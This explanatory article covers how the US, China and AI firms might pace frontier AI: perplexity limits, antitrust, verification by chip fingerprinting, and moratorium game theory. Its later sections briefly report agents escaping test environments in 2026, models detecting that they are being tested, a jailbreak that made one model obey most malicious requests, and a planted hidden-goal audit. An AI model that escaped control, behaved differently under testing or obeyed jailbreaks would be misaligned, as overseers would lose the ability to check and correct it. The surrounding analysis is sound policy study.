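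Perplexity is useful for this purpose because companies already calculate it and because it improves fairly smoothly as they train larger models, while scores on many tests jump or reach their maximum.

Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

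Kaplan's objection is strong because a company could respect the limit and still build a more dangerous model. Perplexity scores from different companies would also need careful comparison, since they depend on the test text and on how each model divides words into tokens. Combining several measures would make the limit harder to evade but also harder to agree on. Still, two rivals had published ideas about the same limit within a week, which is more than readers of most accounts of the race would expect.

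### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of what customers pay for. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their case relies mainly on the chief executives' public replies to Amodei, but the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that the executives had similar opinions.

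A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court said that only Congress could decide that competition itself was harmful. A court could reject an agreement to develop AI more slowly for the same reason.

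Companies have more freedom to share safety research or set technical standards, which courts usually judge by weighing their effects on competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a poll of competition-law experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan before carrying it out. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted the experts anonymously.

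Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had sought a broad exemption, which the administration saw as an attempt to keep competitors out. The head of the Federal Trade Commission also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable because companies in other industries have used safety as a pretext for limiting competition.

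A company can thus legally slow down alone, but it would lose ground to its competitors. If companies agreed on a common pace, each would lose less ground, but the agreement would be legally risky. A statute would avoid this problem because it would bind every company without an agreement between them. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a statute that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

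### Who would check?

Even a legal agreement would fail if companies could cheat without being noticed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety advances half as fast as AI development at full speed, and rivals take four months to notice cheating, a company that cheats gains a hidden two-month lead. That is a large reward when the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

Embedded evaluators are meant to shorten that time. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has been working with some since September. They could probably tell whether a large training run had started, because it occupies many chips for weeks. They would find it harder to judge whether a hundred small experiments amounted to forbidden progress, or whether a company had moved its best ideas to a team they never met.

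Bank supervisors also have legal authority, whereas a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. If the evaluators were free to announce their departure, it would at least warn the other companies. But the arrangement covers only the companies that join, so a company that stays out can keep racing without breaking any promise.

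## Can rival governments cooperate on AI safety?

A government can impose rules on every AI company in its territory, including those that would never join a voluntary agreement, but not on companies in a rival country. Limiting the whole race would therefore require at least the United States and China to agree. So far the two have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has publicly agreed to limit how capable its models become or how fast it develops them.

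An AI that nobody could control would threaten both the United States and China, as would terrorists who used AI to plan an attack. But both countries also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together, as Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### What stands in the way?

The most basic obstacle is fear of cheating. A government that slows down while its rival secretly carries on could permanently lose its lead. Calls to slow down also arouse suspicion. President Trump called Dario Amodei's push for a slower pace a conspiracy to help China, while China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

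Inspection could reduce the fear of cheating, but an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is computing may also learn secrets, such as how a company trains its models or what an army uses them for. Governments also have reason to worry about who the inspectors are. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq's weapons.

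Shared safety research can also make a rival's AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it safer. OpenAI later used the method on its language models, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without this training. The method helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, and it could also make an army's AI agents follow orders more reliably.

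Finally, governments use talks as a bargaining chip. China cancelled military and climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. The current AI talks could be halted in the same way. The two governments held their first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but a dispute over tariffs could end the discussion of safety.

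### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks specifically about the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words, so neither can easily deny having made it.

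The commitment required little of them. Neither was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and the leaders set up no way to check compliance. The commitment also doesn't cover AI that warns of an attack or advises a commander, which could still help start a war by mistake.

The Geneva talks did not become a regular series. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to China's foreign ministry (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

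### An "AI Force" and a summit in Washington

On September 19, 2026, four days before Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Trump rejected calls to slow AI development and announced that he would form an "AI Force". He compared it to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. But *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) reports that in his post he hinted at a role in law enforcement and argued that the existing courts could deal with bad behaviour. On that description, the AI Force would pursue people who misuse AI rather than limit what companies build. In the same post, Trump called the fear that superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax, according to *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (CBS News, 2026).

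That weekend Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was negotiating with Chinese officials over a channel for AI emergencies. On September 24, hours before he met Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) compares these remarks with China's account of the meeting, in which Xi said that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and that AI must stay under human control.

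The two governments made two agreements on AI at the summit. They established a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced that both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Trump prefers. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives China's own list of results, uses "AI" throughout. The two governments were already describing the same agreement differently a day after the summit, although the name itself hardly matters.

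Neither government has defined an "incident". According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States had proposed before the summit that alerts cover incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear what would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

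The channel could still be useful. If AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack. A prompt warning could prevent that mistake if Beijing believed it. But a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to call it an accident, so a warning would need supporting evidence, such as the agents' records.

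Communication in a crisis also requires the other side to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the Washington summit, the two armed forces agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

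### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, three days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. Their governments' accounts of what they agreed on AI differ a good deal:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump: it is good to have "at least minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions | Bessent: humans should always be involved | Not mentioned |
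| Human control of AI in general | Bessent, before the meeting: human judgement should stay in command | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
| Safety risks | Bessent, before the meeting: the two sides expect to exchange methods for testing models | Xi: the two countries should communicate and coordinate more |
| Published joint text on AI | None | None |

The Chinese column comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent's expectations come from a November 10 speech, which *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

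Trump used the phrase "minimum guardrails" in an interview with NBC but said that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase is a small change in tone from September, when he was reluctant to add any new guardrails, but it commits neither country to anything.

The understanding on military decisions is more specific, but it relies on Bessent's account. He described it on television the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, AI should not act by itself in "major military actions". A ship's air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile, or a drone that chooses its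 own target, would break the first rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

China's silence does not prove that Xi refused. His call for AI to remain under human control is compatible with what Bessent described, and short official accounts leave things out. But China can disown a promise that only an American official has announced. The 2024 understanding was narrower but is better established because both governments published it.

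On the day of the meeting, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is consistent with his wider policy of accepting talks with Xi and informal promises but rejecting rules that an international body could impose on American companies. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made the same distinction in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A treaty between the two governments would need no global body, but it would limit American developers, and Trump has said he will not hinder them.

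Officials discussed AI at the September trade talks, before the summit formally established the dialogue, and the leaders discussed it in Shenzhen, but it is debatable whether either counts as a meeting of the dialogue. Both governments had planned a separate session for November, but neither appears to have announced one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

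### Wider efforts

Most of the wider efforts lack the full support of either the United States or China. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual dialogue where governments discuss how to govern it. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while China voted in favor. The panel also does not cover military AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, which would give Beijing more influence over the rules.

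The network of government AI safety institutes includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Its members compare methods for testing models. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the science and proposes no rules. China was among the countries that nominated experts to advise on it. The United States took part in the first edition, in 2025, but declined to back the second, as Time reported in February 2026.

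Britain hopes to bring China and the United States into one AI agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Both countries belong to the G20, but as Stan notes, the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. Burnham may therefore have to choose between a text that the United States will sign and one that places strong demands on it.

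### How could anyone check an agreement?

The difficulty of verification, or checking that a party complies, depends on what the agreement forbids. A limit on large training runs would be among the easiest to check, because these runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the largest data centres are | Usable now, but can miss small or disguised sites |
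| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has | Feasible for new chips, since few companies make them; weak for chips already sold or smuggled |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and how they are connected | Technically possible now, but governments have agreed no procedure |
| Records of training runs | What the chips were used for | Researchers have tested parts of it; no complete system exists |

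A chip count would have to be very thorough. By a rough calculation, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could do as much computation in two months as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. They would need about 14 megawatts of electricity, no more than many factories use, so they might not stand out in satellite images. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

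Even a perfect count would not show what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the developer which run produced each fingerprint.
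4. They repeat a small part of that run. If the result does not match the fingerprint, or if the developer has no record to offer, they have found a possible violation.

Inspectors would not have to check many chips. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 10,000. The developer could also keep most of its secrets, because a fingerprint does not reveal the model itself and inspectors could repeat the training inside a building that both sides trust.

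The method fails if the country hides the chips or tampers with the fingerprints. It also works less well for some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers. To an inspector, much of that work looks like a chatbot serving customers.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches to check compliance with AI agreements, including security features in chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several overlapping methods would make cheating harder, since a government that got around the chip security would still have to prevent its engineers from reporting the violation. But the technical approaches need much more research, and whistleblowers would face greater danger in China than in the United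 States.

Governments also have to trust the equipment. A country may see a chip that reports to an inspector as a spying device, particularly if a rival designed it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

### What research could rivals share?

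Rivals could build this trust by developing the equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four dangers of working with a rival. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

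They compared several areas of research and found two that looked suitable for cooperation: verification methods and shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for developing and handling AI safely. Verification research reveals little about how to build a better model, and both countries need to trust the result. An agreed procedure for reporting incidents reveals even less.

Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models carries more risk than the incident channel. A test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus may itself contain useful knowledge about viruses, and a rival could train its models to do well on a hacking test. The two countries could reduce this risk by discussing how to design and score tests without sharing the questions.

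The study analyzes the risks of cooperation so that governments can manage them. It did not measure the results of real joint projects, and the researchers had no access to the secrets that intelligence agencies would want to protect. Its conclusion about verification is still persuasive, because a checking method that only one side understands is of little use to the other.

### Two Cold War treaties

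The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now, yet their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed inspectors to work at the gates of a rival's weapons factory. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991.

The treaty allowed each side to station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk was hard to monitor because it assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, that had a stage resembling part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors measured what left the gates and used X-ray equipment to look inside part of a missile's container. This let them tell the two missiles apart without seeing the whole design. Checking an AI model's fingerprint has the same aim. The inspections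 ended in 2001, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

AI would be much harder to control in this way. Missiles are large and have no civilian use, and destroying them removes the threat. A model fits on a few storage drives, so a government that deleted one in front of inspectors could keep a copy. Companies also use the chips that train models to serve ordinary customers, so few countries would agree to destroy them. And the missile treaty took six years from first talks to signing, while American and Chinese companies release stronger models every few months.

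The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that states can cheat on a treaty that has no inspections. It banned developing biological weapons but gave nobody the power to check. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

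Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without reliably catching cheats. A government could make the same argument against inspecting AI companies.

The AI problem is easier than that of biological weapons in two respects. The largest training runs need data centres that satellites can see, whereas anthrax can be grown in an ordinary building. Governments may also be less tempted to cheat on agreements about some kinds of AI. Soviet leaders expected to aim their biological weapons at other people, but a government that secretly built an AI it could not control would endanger itself. If it believed in that danger, it would have reason to keep an agreement not to build one.

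The comparison is closest for promises about the military use of AI. A drone that asks an officer to approve each strike can look exactly like one that does not, and a software change can turn one into the other. If the United States and China ever put in writing what Bessent described after Shenzhen, each would have to take the other's word, as the countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention did.

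## Should a country race, deter its rivals or agree to limits?

Until rivals can check each other's promises about AI, each government has to decide how to protect itself. It can try to stay ahead, threaten to sabotage any rival that seeks dominance, negotiate limits anyway, or concentrate on using AI well and withstanding its dangers. Advocates of one strategy often borrow parts of the others. Much of their debate is about superintelligence, which nobody is known to have built.

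### Staying ahead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither. Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, the Chinese state has put them to use faster, and cheap Chinese data centres have spread through poorer countries.

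The paper argues for a lead partly to protect freedom, because authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out repression and powerful AI could remove that limit. It also argues for a lead on safety grounds, because when rivals are level, companies rush their releases and governments avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a country with a two-year lead could perhaps spend six months of it on making its models safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a larger lead takes fewer risks, which supports this reasoning.

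Ordinary safety rules would delay AI development by much less than six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. It also estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, which it treats as a lead of one to two years. By that conversion, a 2 percent increase in training costs would shorten the lead by three to six days.

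But the actual lead in late 2026 was about three months. Amodei suggested spending a quarter of the lead on safety, which would be roughly three weeks. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether the US government would use any lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about controlling superintelligence.

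Anthropic says the lead is small because Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on American models' answers. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Amodei also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the danger depends on how carefully people build it. Since September he has wanted American companies to slow down as well as stay ahead, but he still opposes a pause.

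The American lead would grow from three months to twelve by the end of 2028 only if Chinese laboratories took two years to cover ground that American ones covered in 15 months. That is possible if the controls work much better than they have so far. Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, because they would hinder its Chinese competitors and promote American AI abroad.

### Threatening sabotage

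*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with superintelligence would threaten everyone else's survival whether it controlled the technology or lost control of it. They therefore expect other states to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, and the expectation of sabotage to discourage anyone from starting one. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

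A state could escalate its interference in five steps:

1. Spy on the rival's project.
2. Secretly sabotage it, for instance by having hackers or insiders corrupt the training so that the model turns out worse.
3. Openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply through computer networks.
4. Bomb the data centre.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

To keep the standoff stable, states would have to tell each other about these steps in advance, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, and let rivals see enough to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot business. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the basic standoff already exists, because data centres are hard to defend, and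 that it doesn't need long treaty negotiations.

A country might not recognise a rival's bid for dominance in time to stop it. The decisive advance could be a software improvement that only a few researchers know about, running in a data centre that also serves customers. The country might attack too early and destroy a harmless business, or attack too late to achieve anything. Sabotage also tends to delay projects rather than end them. Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A country may also decide not to attack at all. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

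Escalation would also be hard to control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over research that looks harmless, though leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

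Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But sabotage that looks like a software fault can't deter anyone who doesn't know it happened, although it avoids a crisis. And a standoff that depends on inspections has much the same verification problem as a treaty. MAIM is more persuasive as a warning about what a race for dominance could provoke than as a plan for controlling such a race.

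### Agreeing to limits

Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement could survive imperfect inspection, because a country can be better off holding back even if it isn't sure its rival will. In their illustrative example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better if p is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent.

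That low figure depends on a race being much worse than restraint for both sides. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would also show restraint. Katzke and Futerman would limit a treaty to superintelligence, because ordinary AI already has too many civilian and military uses. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from those uses. That is less certain now that the leading AI companies train their most advanced models for paying customers.

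*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates when a moratorium would serve both countries' interests. Each country can race or pause to make its AI safe. One of them eventually builds superintelligence, with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps control | 1 | 1 − W |
| The winner loses control | −C | −C |

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C is the harm from losing control. The winner loses control 15 percent of the time if it raced and never if it paused.

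If two equally capable countries both pause, with W at 1 and little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing country's chance rises to 82 percent. With C at 1, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57, which is more than the 0.5 from pausing, so the country races. With C at 2, racing is worth about 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so it pauses.

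With these settings, the paper's formulas reduce to a simple condition. A moratorium is stable if, for both countries,

C ≥ 5.2 × W × q − 1

where q is the chance that the country's rival would win if both paused. The weaker country has the higher q, so the moratorium depends on whether that country accepts it. With W at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Two equal rivals | A leader with a 90% chance of winning |
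|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, weaker rival races |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, weaker rival races |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A large lead can therefore prevent a moratorium that equal rivals could keep, because the weaker country sees racing as its only chance. If both countries fear disaster more, a large lead helps, because the leader will pause no matter what its rival does, and the rival then has no reason to race. Anthropic's claim that talks with China go best when America is far ahead is true in only part of this range. A smaller winner's advantage makes agreement easier. At a W of 0.7, equal rivals can keep a moratorium once C reaches 0.8.

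Hendrycks and colleagues object to a moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban, and because without verification each side would keep developing them in secret. One reply is Katzke and Futerman's 11 percent figure. Another is that a government afraid of losing control of AI has its own reason to stop.

But many governments may not be that afraid. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024 as evidence that the perceived danger is rising. In September 2026, however, the president of the leading country called the danger a hoax. The model also assumes that pausing makes superintelligence completely safe, but Lifland thinks making it safe could take many years. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

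*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, presents three dangers of racing: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI. It also expresses caution about a moratorium, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. It describes research on keeping AI under control as more promising. A country could share this research even without a treaty, since nobody gains if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

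Lifland would combine several of these strategies. The United States would pause first to gain time and show China that it was serious. It would then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

### Adapting to AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress at the frontier. For example, a drug that AI designs in a day would still need years of clinical trials. They suggest studying whether simulations or better regulation could shorten those trials. By this reasoning, a country that reforms its hospitals and regulators could gain more from AI than one with a slightly better model.

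The idea builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to the dangers. They consider resilience the most neglected defence.

However, slow institutions delay AI's benefits more than its harms. A hospital needs approval to use a new drug, while a hacker can use a new model the day it comes out. An AI that could do its own research might also improve too fast for society to adapt. But Kapoor and colleagues point to a test in which expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Companies have released stronger models since that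 test came out in July, and the researchers plan to repeat it regularly.

The hacking cases give better support for resilience, because the break-in in Taiwan relied on weaknesses that the agencies could have fixed. Fixing such weaknesses helps a country whether it races, deters or negotiates, and it doesn't require anyone else's consent. But it would be a poor defence against an AI that nobody could control.

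### The view from China and from smaller states

China may already have chosen a version of the adoption strategy. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan that some observers call "fast follow". Under this plan, China accepts being a year or two behind America in models while it spends a decade catching up in chips, but puts AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than America does. The US government has promoted the idea of a race to superintelligence more than the Chinese government has, but in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

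A secure American lead looks like a threat to China. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists want each side to remain vulnerable to the other, and that superintelligence could end this mutual vulnerability. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while its rival had "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept limits that keep it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten what he calls "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Deterrence may suit China better than the United States, because sabotage is most useful to the country that is behind.

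Most states cannot win the race. In the moratorium model, they get either the loser's payoff or a share of the disaster, so they have the clearest interest in limits but the least power to impose them. A strategy of staying ahead would give them access to American AI but make them dependent on it. Deterrence could put them near the fighting, especially Taiwan, whose chip factories both superpowers need. A few have leverage, such as the Netherlands, where the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines is based. Resilience is the part of the problem that the others can work on without anyone's permission.

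### What would settle the argument?

The four strategies rest on different answers to four questions:

| | Can a lead be decisive? | Will people lose control? | Can rivals check a deal? | Does it matter who wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay ahead** | Yes | A serious risk, but time and care reduce it | Not well enough to rely on | Yes, a great deal |
| **Deter** | Yes | Very likely if AI takes over AI research at full speed | Only with a threat behind it | Any monopoly is dangerous |
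| **Agree to limits** | Yes, for the sake of argument | Likelier in a race | Well enough | Less than avoiding the race |
| **Adapt** | Less than institutions | One risk among several | Capable models will spread anyway | Less than how society adapts |

**A decisive lead.** A lead in AI would be decisive against a nuclear power only if AI could overcome that country's nuclear weapons, for example by finding all its submarines. Nobody has demonstrated such an ability, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. In Ukraine, production and quick adoption seem to matter more than a few months' lead in models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities a country should lead in, by how much and for how long. If AI speeds up its own development as Anthropic expects, America's lead should grow steadily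 over the next year or two. If the lead stays near three months, a decisive one will look less likely.

**Loss of control.** In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These are opinions about systems nobody has built. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 are firmer evidence that developers can lose control of today's agents, but they are not evidence that the loss would be permanent. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) accepts that AIs pose risks but rejects the idea that they are going rogue.

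Ordinary safety tests cannot settle this question, because leading models can often detect that they are being tested. A better test is to plant a hidden goal in a model and ask independent teams to find it. Anthropic tried this in 2025, and three of four teams succeeded. If teams kept succeeding as models grew more capable, the case for staying ahead would be stronger. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton accepted a risk of three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The 15 percent risk in the moratorium model is 50,000 times higher.

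**Verification.** Amodei told ChinaTalk that treaties might make things 10 percent safer, while Katzke and Futerman think existing verification methods could support a ban on superintelligence. Governments would learn more from a trial of these methods than from further theory. The United States and China could each hide small training runs in declared data centres, let the other's inspectors look for them, and record how many the inspectors found and what secrets they learned in the process. Undeclared data centres would remain a problem even if the trial succeeded.

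**The winner's political system.** Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick to get past models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But the companies that disclosed escaped AI agents in 2026 were all American-owned, perhaps partly because American companies disclose more. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled superintelligence inside the United States could gain enough power to end American democracy.

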